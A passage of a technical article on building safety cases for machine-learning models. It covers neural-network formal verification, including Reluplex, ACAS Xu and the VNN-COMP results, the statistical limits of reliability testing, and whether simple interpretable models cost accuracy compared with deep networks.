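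A small deviation can also be misleading, because both models may share the same error. If a hospital compared a new pneumonia model with an old one, and both had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, the search would find no disagreement about asthma.

### Searching a deep network

Wei and colleagues leave specialised methods for deep networks to later work. Most research on networks is instead about whether any input in a given region makes a single model's output break a given rule. Answering this question with a mathematical proof or a counterexample is called formal verification.

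Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that everything else in such a network is linear. Here is a tiny example with two units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, only the first unit is active and y = x. If x is negative, only the second is active and y = −x. The graph is a V, made of two straight pieces. A larger network likewise splits its input space into many regions with flat boundaries and is a linear function within each. Standard software can quickly find the worst output in one region.

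The number of regions makes this difficult. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of these combinations never occur, but finding out which ones do is part of the problem.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find a counterexample, or rule one out, for every network. This is because a logic puzzle can be turned into a network in which an input violates the property only if it solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have searched for a method that fast for decades without success. However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases,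 and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

Most of the best current tools combine bound propagation with branching. In the example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. **Bound.** Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This doesn't prove the rule, because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 at once, which can't happen.
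2. **Branch.** The tool splits the problem according to whether the first unit is active. If x is positive, the second unit gives 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the rule.

If a case still fails, the tool splits it again, until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, so leading tools bound each unit's output between two sloping lines instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, the upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, which proves the rule without any split.

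### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five inputs that describe the movements of the aircraft and another one nearby. Its output is either advice to turn or "clear of conflict".

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear conditions. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary, which means many units never need splitting.

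The researchers proved that the networks they checked always give "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never give it if the aircraft is close and on a collision course. Testing could not prove this. A computer could run all 312 million combinations of 50 values per input, but the inputs are continuous, so a dangerous combination could lie between two tested points.

These networks have since become a standard test, with 186 combinations of a network and a property. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. Branching matters a great deal, since these three tools proved the property in 139 cases, while a deliberately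 basic tool that computes bounds without branching proved only 54.

In the other 47 cases, the tools found an input that violates the property. "Solved" means the tool reached an answer, which may be that the network is unsafe.

### What the 2026 competition could solve

The competition is growing. It had 24 main benchmarks in 2026, compared with 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Its results vary a lot between benchmarks:

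| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Violations found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

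The difficulty of a problem depends on how much of the input may change as well as on the size of the network, so the last row does not show that size no longer matters. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel. The problems with photographs and traffic signs all concern small changes to particular images, while the control benchmark requires a property to hold for every state the system can be in. Such proofs over a whole operating domain are practical for networks with a handful of inputs, but the competition includes nothing comparable for camera images.

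The percentages also depend on which problems each benchmark includes. The benchmark with 100 classes leaves out images that a basic method could easily verify, so the 80% is lower than it would be on ordinary images. Another benchmark deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, and it solved 63% of the problems in that benchmark.

The tool ACT's result on small vision transformers, a type of image network, looks too good. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported only 123. The benchmark excludes nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also received penalties for ten results on other benchmarks. Its 100% score needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

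Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but there is usually no simple way to check a proof. A safety case that cites a proof therefore also needs evidence that the verifier works. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the verifier competition, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN received one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds at every step. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

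### How hard is it to explain one output?

The same kind of analysis can compare models by how hard it is to answer questions about them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) defines one class of models as strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. This definition doesn't require judging what people find clear, but the ranking can change with the question.

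One such question is "minimum change required", which asks whether changing at most k inputs can reverse the output. This is the question that the counterfactuals for the ventilator network left open. For yes-or-no inputs, the difficulty depends on the model:

- **Linear model:** sort the inputs by how far flipping each one moves the score towards the other answer, and flip the most effective ones first.
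- **Decision tree:** go through the leaves with the other answer and count how many inputs would have to change to reach each one.
- **Deep network:** if k equals the number of inputs, the question becomes whether any input gives the other answer, which is as hard as the logic puzzles.

"Count completions" is the problem of finding how many ways of filling in the remaining inputs give a certain output when some inputs are fixed. This is easy for a tree, where one adds up the sizes of the matching leaves. It is hard for a linear model with arbitrary weights, even though such a model is easy to explain by another standard. The problem then amounts to counting the subsets of a list of numbers whose sum stays below a limit, and nobody knows a fast exact method for that.

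These results matter less for small problems. With 25 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can run any small network on all 33 million combinations and answer both questions exactly. A more common difficulty is that many of those combinations are unrealistic. *Hard to Explain* (2024) restates the questions with a "context indicator", a function that marks which inputs count as realistic, so that an impossible patient can't be used as an explanation.

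### Only the property that someone wrote down

A proof covers only the property that someone has written down, whether the model is a linear regression or a deep network. The rule for ACAS Xu could be written because its inputs are quantities such as speeds and angles, so "close and on a collision course" can be expressed as limits on five numbers. Nobody has equivalent limits on pixel values that define a pedestrian. Image benchmarks instead mostly use the rule that the answer must not change when a given picture changes slightly, which does not test whether the original answer was right.

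Some researchers avoid this problem by attaching a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. Another network then estimates the distance from that image. The benchmark's rule requires the two distances to roughly agree. This setup replaces thousands of pixels with five inputs that have a clear meaning. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving that the rule held in 8 and finding violations in 12. But each proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

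The maximum deviation approach compares the model with a reference model instead of a written rule. This works for mortgages, where banks have scoring methods they trust, but there is no trusted simple model for recognising pedestrians.

Even for ACAS Xu, more properties can always be added to the list to check. A new benchmark in 2026 had 50 problems about monotonicity, the requirement that an output never move in the wrong direction as an input rises. Four tools found a violation in every problem. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the properties, so it is unclear whether any of the violations would matter in flight. The violations don't invalidate the 139 earlier proofs, which cover different properties.

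## Do test results predict how the model will behave in use?

A proof covers only the properties that someone has written down, so most safety cases for learned models also rely on tests. How well the test results predict the failure rate in use depends mainly on how many tests there are and how closely they match the conditions of use, and less on the type of model.

### What a clean test record shows

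If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in n tests, 3/n is therefore the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Each failure makes the target harder to reach:

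| Failures seen | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The 95% means that a model with a true failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would pass all 30,000 tests at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model is good enough. A developer who submits twenty models that all fail slightly too often can expect about one of them to pass.

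The calculation doesn't depend on the type of model, but it assumes that the tests are independent and representative. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 30,000 in 50 minutes, perhaps all on one road on one sunny afternoon, so they are nowhere near 30,000 independent tests.

A representative test set can still contain too few examples of rare conditions. If 1% of the inputs in use show snow, a representative set of 30,000 contains about 300 snow images. If the model passes them all, this only shows that its failure rate in snow is below 3/300, or 1%. In a hard winter with 10% snow, the overall failure rate could reach 0.1%, ten times the limit. Burton wants test inputs that represent the conditions of use and are good at exposing failures. These aims conflict, because extra snow images make the test set less representative. Engineers can resolve this by testing each kind of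 weather separately and weighting the results by how common each kind is.

### Very low failure rates

In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone can't show the failure rates that the most critical systems need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours, so engineers would have to wait a long time to see even one failure:

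| Copies on test at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, add that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. They also consider fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, fixing bugs reduced the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

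Testing takes much less time for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps in practice, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually also need more time for each one. How often a system receives inputs also matters a great deal when setting a target failure rate. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may be excellent for a model that assesses each hospital patient once, but at that rate a network that processes ten images a second would produce an average of 3.6 wrong outputs an hour.

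Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance,

chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half, and the chance that it will run for another 10,000 is 9%. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion hours. An engineer who wants to claim more than this needs strong, well-justified prior beliefs about the program.

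A good development method is one possible reason to expect a model to work in use, but it doesn't add much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes out of ten.

In their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stand by their argument but reject the fixed limits others had read into it, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can gather. Faster computers now allow far more simulated tests, but this makes it more important that the simulator is realistic and that the program checking the answers is correct. Checking the answers is harder for a pedestrian detector than for a relief valve,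 because nobody can write a simple rule for which answers are right.

The 1993 paper also explains why engineers in other fields need fewer tests. A beam that carries ten tonnes will carry five, so one test under a heavy load covers all lighter loads. Ordinary software has no such continuity, since one unusual combination of inputs can trigger a bug. A linear model has some, because its score moves steadily in a known direction as an input rises. Tests at both ends of a range therefore also cover the middle, provided the right answer changes just as steadily. The tyre-noise team used a similar argument to reduce its field tests.

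### Does training always give the same model?

Test results apply to the exact weights that the engineers tested. If they train the model again, they need to know whether they will get the same one. Training a logistic regression often means minimising

average error on the training data + (λ/2) × (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ²)

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The whole function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so every training run that reaches that point ends with the same weights, wherever it starts, as long as the data and λ stay the same.

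The form of the penalty affects which model is selected. In the earlier example, two temperature sensors always agreed in the training data, so the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − 8x₂ fitted equally well. Their squared weights add up to 4, 2 and 164, so penalising that sum selects x₁ + x₂. Another common penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2, 2 and 18 for these models. The first two then tie, and the software may return either.

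The squared penalty also limits how much a single training example can matter. For a model without the constant b₀, replacing one of n examples moves the list of weights by a straight-line distance of at most

2R / (λn)

where R is the length of the longest list of inputs. With R = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.02. One wrong label therefore can't change the model much, and engineers can prove this without retraining it.

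The training of a deep network has many low points. Which one it reaches can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds can do equally well in tests and still behave differently on other inputs. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data don't determine which of several functions the training will produce. Here is an invented example, with a test set that contains no snow:

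| | Failure rate in the test | Failure rate in snow | Failure rate in use, with 1% snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1% | 2% | 0.12% |
| Network B | 0.1% | 40% | 0.50% |

Two networks can get the same test results and still behave differently in conditions the test set doesn't cover, such as snow. Training several networks with different seeds can help to find such gaps. If the networks disagree about many snow images, the training data probably didn't settle how to handle snow. Engineers can discover this without labeling the images. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no gap, because all the networks may have learned the same mistake.

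Logistic regression's single solution is a smaller advantage than it seems, because a manufacturer can train a deep network once, freeze the weights and test exactly those weights. The seed then matters only if the manufacturer retrains the network, since the new version needs its own tests. A simple model can also be underspecified. The penalty always produces x₁ + x₂ for the temperature sensors, but the data contained no evidence that this is better than 2x₁, which would work better if the second sensor failed in use.

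### Guarantees from the training data

Statistical learning theory tries to bound a model's error from its training data alone, without a separate test set. A classic bound uses the model type's capacity h, which is the largest number of points that models of this type can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but it can't do this for any four points. For linear classifiers with d inputs, h = d + 1. One standard version of the bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

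true error ≤ training error + √( (h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

With ten inputs, 30,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the added term is about 6 percentage points. A sharper version of the bound, for classifiers that make no training errors, gives a limit of about 1%. A separate test with 30,000 test cases and no failures gives a limit of 0.01%. Engineers would need almost five million training examples, all classified correctly, to get the same limit from the sharper bound.

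The capacity bound is much weaker because it has to hold for every linear classifier at once, including the one chosen in training because it happened to fit the data, while a separate test concerns only one classifier that was already fixed. The bound is a theoretical advantage of simple models, but it adds little to a safety case that already includes a good test set.

The classic bound on error for new inputs is usually useless for deep networks. A large enough network can fit any labels on its training examples, even labels chosen by coin toss. It would then have zero training error but still be wrong on about half of new inputs. A bound based only on the type of network and its training error must cover this case, so it can't go below 50% for a network that large.

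To do better, a bound has to use something about the particular network that training produced. One option is to compress it. If the network fits into k bits, using a coding scheme chosen before training, then with probability 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √( (k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Suppose a network has 25 million weights of 32 bits each and a million training images. The added term is then more than 1,600 percentage points, which is meaningless. If someone could compress the network to 100,000 bits without changing its answers much, the term would fall to about 19 points. A term of that size would show that the network hasn't merely memorised its examples, but it would still be nearly 2,000 times too large for a target of 1 in 10,000.

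All these bounds also assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Neither a capacity bound nor a compressed network protects against distribution shift, where the inputs in use come from a different distribution.

### Predictions far from the training data

Linear regression has a useful feature for unfamiliar inputs. It can give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next measurement with a stated probability. With one input x, the interval is

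prediction ± t × s × √( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S )

Here s is the typical size of the errors, x̄ is the average input in the training data, S is the sum of the squared distances from that average, and t is about 2 for a 95% interval. The interval widens as x moves away from x̄.

Suppose a linear regression predicts a car's stopping distance from the road temperature. The road temperatures in its 50 training measurements have an average of 20°C and a standard deviation of 5°C, and the residual standard deviation is 1 metre. The 95% prediction interval is ±2.0 metres at 20°C. At −10°C it is ±2.7 metres, although ice could make the stopping distance several times longer.

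The formula assumes that, at all temperatures, the true relationship is a straight line and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large. The extra width covers uncertainty about the slope, but not the possibility that the line bends at the freezing point. The interval is still better than the single number that an ordinary deep network returns, but a safety case should use it only within the range of the training data, or where there is a good physical reason to expect a straight line.

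A logistic regression does worse, because its predicted probabilities become more extreme as the input moves away from the decision boundary. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a road is wet from the loudness x of the tyres, using the score s = 0.4 × (x − 70). Its training data lie between 60 and 80 decibels. At 75 decibels it gives a probability of 88%. Fresh snow muffles the sound to 45 decibels, so the score is −10 and the model gives a probability of 99.995% that the road isn't wet. A controller that therefore treated the road as dry would make the dangerous error. A prototype classifier with a distance threshold would reject the same sound because it is too unlike that of a dry road.

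Deep networks with ReLU units have the same fault. Such a network becomes a linear function once the input moves far enough in any fixed direction, so its scores usually keep growing and its confidence approaches 100%. For both types of model, engineers need a separate check that an input resembles the training data.

Such a check can't detect shifts in which the inputs look the same but the right answers change. If a hospital followed the pneumonia models' asthma rule and sent asthma patients home, their records would look the same as before, but more patients would die. Running the model beforehand without showing doctors its predictions wouldn't reveal this, because the doctors would still give these patients intensive care.

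### Adding what engineers already know

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that claims of very low failure rates need strong prior beliefs. Bayesian statistics combines such beliefs with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers seldom know enough to specify one. If they choose a convenient curve, they add assumptions they can't justify, and these can dominate the result when the tests produce few or no failures.

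*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The engineer states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the tests.

If there are no failures in n tests, the worst case is easy to find. Call the engineering goal ε, the confidence that the system meets it θ, and the rate that the safety case has to show p. The worst distribution puts all of θ at exactly ε, the highest failure rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where unacceptable systems are hardest to tell apart from good ones. Bayes' theorem then gives

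confidence after the tests = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ )

For a goal of 1 in 100,000 and a required rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these numbers:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in the required rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, an engineer who claims 95% confidence at the start doesn't need any tests, so an assessor should examine the reasons for that prior belief as closely as the test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that strong prior confidence could reduce the road testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount.

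A single failed test can greatly increase the number of tests needed. The method also uses a lower limit on the failure rate, since even a car with perfect software can have a burst tyre. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an illustration. If one test fails, the worst distribution puts the 90% at this lower limit instead of at the goal. A nearly perfect system would almost never fail a test, so the failure is strong evidence that the system is not nearly perfect. The number of tests needed rises from 8,300 to about 261,000 with a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, or to about 54,000 with a lower limit of one in a million.

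Admitting that a model is imperfect can therefore help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that nobody can expect a self-driving car's software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. This supports setting a lower limit above zero on the probability of failure, though engineers still need evidence for the exact figure.

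The prior confidence could come from simulations, the record of similar systems or checks of a simple safety mechanism that can stop the car. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) also suggests using formal verification. In its example, all inputs lie on a line, and a verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of each tested input. The error rate is at most 0.1% if these stretches cover 99.9% of the line, every input is equally likely and the network's answers within the stretches are all correct. The engineer sets θ below 100% to reflect any doubts about the verifier or the labels.

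This works on a line but not for images. For an image with 3,072 values, a region that allows each value to change by up to 8/255 in either direction covers at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of all possible images. Real images are also only a tiny part of all possible images, and nobody knows how much of that part the regions cover. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that linking development work to a numerical error rate is an open challenge.

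An assessor might reasonably start with more confidence in a simple model, because experts can read it and a computer can find its worst output. In the table, raising that starting confidence from 50% to 90% reduces the number of tests needed by about 24,000. But the 90% is only an expert's opinion until someone shows that nine in ten models that pass such a review meet their goals. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers don't even record how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

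The method also assumes that the model and the conditions of use stay the same and that the tests are independent. Zhao and colleagues note a belief among researchers that dependence between tests hardly matters when failures are rare, but they want further studies. The study of self-driving cars extends the method to a new version of a car or a new environment by using two failure rates, one before and one after the change. It also warns against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers have to take over.

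Records of past failures may also lack enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can intervene when a self-driving car plans an unsafe manoeuvre. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show which were which. They find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was a failure. If the car brakes and no accident follows, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking.

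### Weighting each kind of input by its use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a failure rate from the operational profile, which is the probability of each input in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure rate = Σ (probability of cell i in use) × (failure rate within cell i)

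This is the calculation for the different kinds of weather, with far more and far smaller categories. It works for any classifier and has four steps:

1. **Divide the inputs.** Each cell must be smaller than the shortest distance between two known examples with different labels, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** The method spreads each recorded input over its surroundings to get a smooth map of probabilities.
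3. **Test each cell.** The computer draws random inputs from the cell and counts the wrong answers.
4. **Combine the results** with the formula, including the uncertainty of each estimate.

In their main example, the classifier assigns points in a square to classes. The shortest distance between points with different labels was 0.004013, so they used cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The average failure rate over all cells was 0.30%. When each cell was weighted by how often its inputs occur in use, the rate rose to 0.49%, because many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where most errors occur.

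The ordinary test error of the same classifier was 1.8%, more than three times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low failure rate within the cells as a sign that the model is robust. But if the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes for its data, the test error measures the same thing as the estimate, and the two should roughly agree. They also give results for two other artificial datasets:

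| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The difference probably comes from how the method treats cells with no recorded examples. Nobody knows the right answer there, so the method takes the model's most common answer in the cell as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts all of its answers as right. This would also explain why the difference is largest for sparse data, which leave more cells empty. An assessor should therefore trust the higher figure until someone has labelled inputs from the empty cells.

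The stated uncertainty also needs checking. For the main example, Dong and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.4899%, only just above the estimate. Their formula gives this limit only if the numbers they list as variances are actually standard deviations. If the numbers are variances, the limit is about 0.88%.

The space of possible images has far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from these, and test only a random sample of small regions around real images. They tried this on a simulated underwater robot and on a real ground vehicle that reads signs. Adversarial training made the vehicle's sign detector more robust but lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall.

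## What is lost by choosing the simpler model?

Readable weights, exact sensitivity limits and a quick search for the worst output make it easier to show how a simple model behaves, but they don't make it more accurate. If a deep network makes fewer mistakes, choosing the simple model may lead to more accidents, even though the safety argument is stronger.

Suppose engineers have to choose between an additive model and a deep network to warn drivers of ice. Their tests cover the conditions that make up 99% of use. All the numbers here are invented, and the engineers don't know the "actual" ones:

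| | Additive model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Icy roads missed in tested conditions | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Icy roads actually missed in untested conditions | 2% | 5% |
| Highest rate in untested conditions that the evidence leaves open | 4% | 100% |
| **Actual failure rate overall** | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| **Highest overall rate that the evidence leaves open** | 0.34% | 1.10% |

Experts arrived at the 4% limit by reading the additive model's curves and searching for its worst outputs. They have no such limit for the network. If the safety case must show a failure rate below 0.5%, only the additive model passes, although it misses more than twice as many icy roads as the network.

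The network fails only for lack of evidence, which engineers may be able to supply. They would need to show that it misses fewer than 40% of icy roads in the untested conditions. Six independent, representative tests without a miss would show this with 95% confidence, because 0.6⁶ is less than 0.05. But engineers can run those tests only if they know which conditions are untested. More evidence can't reduce the additive model's actual rate of 0.32%.

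### Is there a gap at all?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that engineers rarely have to choose between a simple model and an accurate one. She finds that simple classifiers often perform about as well as deep networks and large ensembles when the data are structured and the inputs have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure.

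Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions, and then reprocessing the data. The most accurate models they found were simple ones with few inputs.

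A model with few inputs also gives people fewer chances to enter something wrong. Rudin compares COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, with a list of three rules based on age and past crimes. She reports that they are equally accurate, but COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires would contain at least one error, compared with about 2% of questionnaires with two entries.

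Still, a difference of one percentage point in error rate can matter a great deal in a safety case. The difference between error rates of 20% and 21% is small, but a model that fails on 1.1% of inputs fails eleven times as often as one that fails on 0.1%. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, acknowledges that even one wrong answer may be too many when the stakes are high. It recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box. This is good advice, but it doesn't cover what to do if the attempt fails.

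### Many models that are almost equally good

There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study the "Rashomon set", named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. It contains every model f in a class that does almost as well on the training data as the best one:

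training error of f ≤ training error of the best model + θ

If the best model has an error of 10% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains all models with an error of up to 11%. A large set is more likely to include a simple model.

Suppose 1% of all complex models are in the set and the simple models are a random sample of 500 complex ones. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only one complex model in 100,000 is in the set, the chance falls to 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues use the same kind of example and admit that it is artificial, because nobody chooses simple models at random.

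Their more realistic result is that a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model if two conditions hold. Every complex model must have a simple model close to it, and the measure of error must be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar errors.

Engineers want to know whether a simple model comes close to the best complex one on new data, but they can't check this directly because nobody knows the true error rates. Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing several quite different algorithms instead. If the algorithms do about equally well on a dataset, the set of nearly optimal models is probably large, and it's worth looking for a simple one.

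*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that simple models are likely to do well when the data are noisy. Whether a patient survives depends partly on chance, so even a very flexible model can't predict it perfectly. A clear photograph of a pedestrian has much less of this noise, which may be one reason the argument works better for hospital records than for images.

The argument has two gaps when used in a safety case. First, a target of one failure in a thousand requires a very small θ, and the set shrinks as θ gets smaller. Second, θ limits only the difference in average error, so a simple model in the set may still make far more of the dangerous errors, for instance in snow.

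### Logistic regression in medicine

The best-known evidence for Rudin's view comes from medicine. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) found 71 studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning on the same patients, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 inputs. They left out studies that made predictions for individual images or signals.

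The 282 comparisons used the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The reviewers checked each for five possible sources of bias, such as tuning a model on the data later used to test it. They then compared log-odds of the AUC, which I convert here for a regression with an AUC of 0.80:

| Comparisons | Number | Difference in log-odds of the AUC (95% interval) | Equivalent AUC for machine learning |
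|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |

Machine learning had an advantage only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias. However, the interval for the comparisons with a lower risk of bias is compatible with a difference of three points in either direction.

The review also didn't strictly compare simple models with complex ones. Christodoulou and colleagues counted single decision trees as machine learning, and these did worse than the other methods, which lowered the machine learning average. Only three of the 26 studies with neural networks clearly used more than one hidden layer. And 79% of the reviewed studies didn't address calibration, so they don't show whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% had the outcome.

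### Does the finding still hold?

Newer comparisons support a weaker version of the finding. Logistic regression still matches the best models on some medical datasets, but on others it misses noticeably more patients.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, tested ten models on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. One was TabPFN, a network its developers pretrained on millions of simulated tables. It takes the hospital's training table as part of its input and predicts a new patient's risk without changing its weights. A safety case for such a model therefore has to specify a fixed table as well as fixed weights.

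On the first dataset, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.831 for logistic regression. Out of 1,000 patients who had the outcome, TabPFN would miss about 120 and logistic regression about 163, with similar rates of false alarms. On the second dataset, a tree ensemble had the best AUC, 0.786, and logistic regression had 0.785. One network had an AUC of 0.350 on the first dataset, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.650, so the researchers may have set it up incorrectly, and the results need confirmation.

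*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve medical tasks. Most differences between TabPFN and the best older method were within 0.02, and the older method did better ten times. However, the best older method was always an ensemble of trees rather than logistic regression. The study therefore gives a hospital little reason to use a pretrained network such as TabPFN, but it doesn't show that a readable model would do as well.

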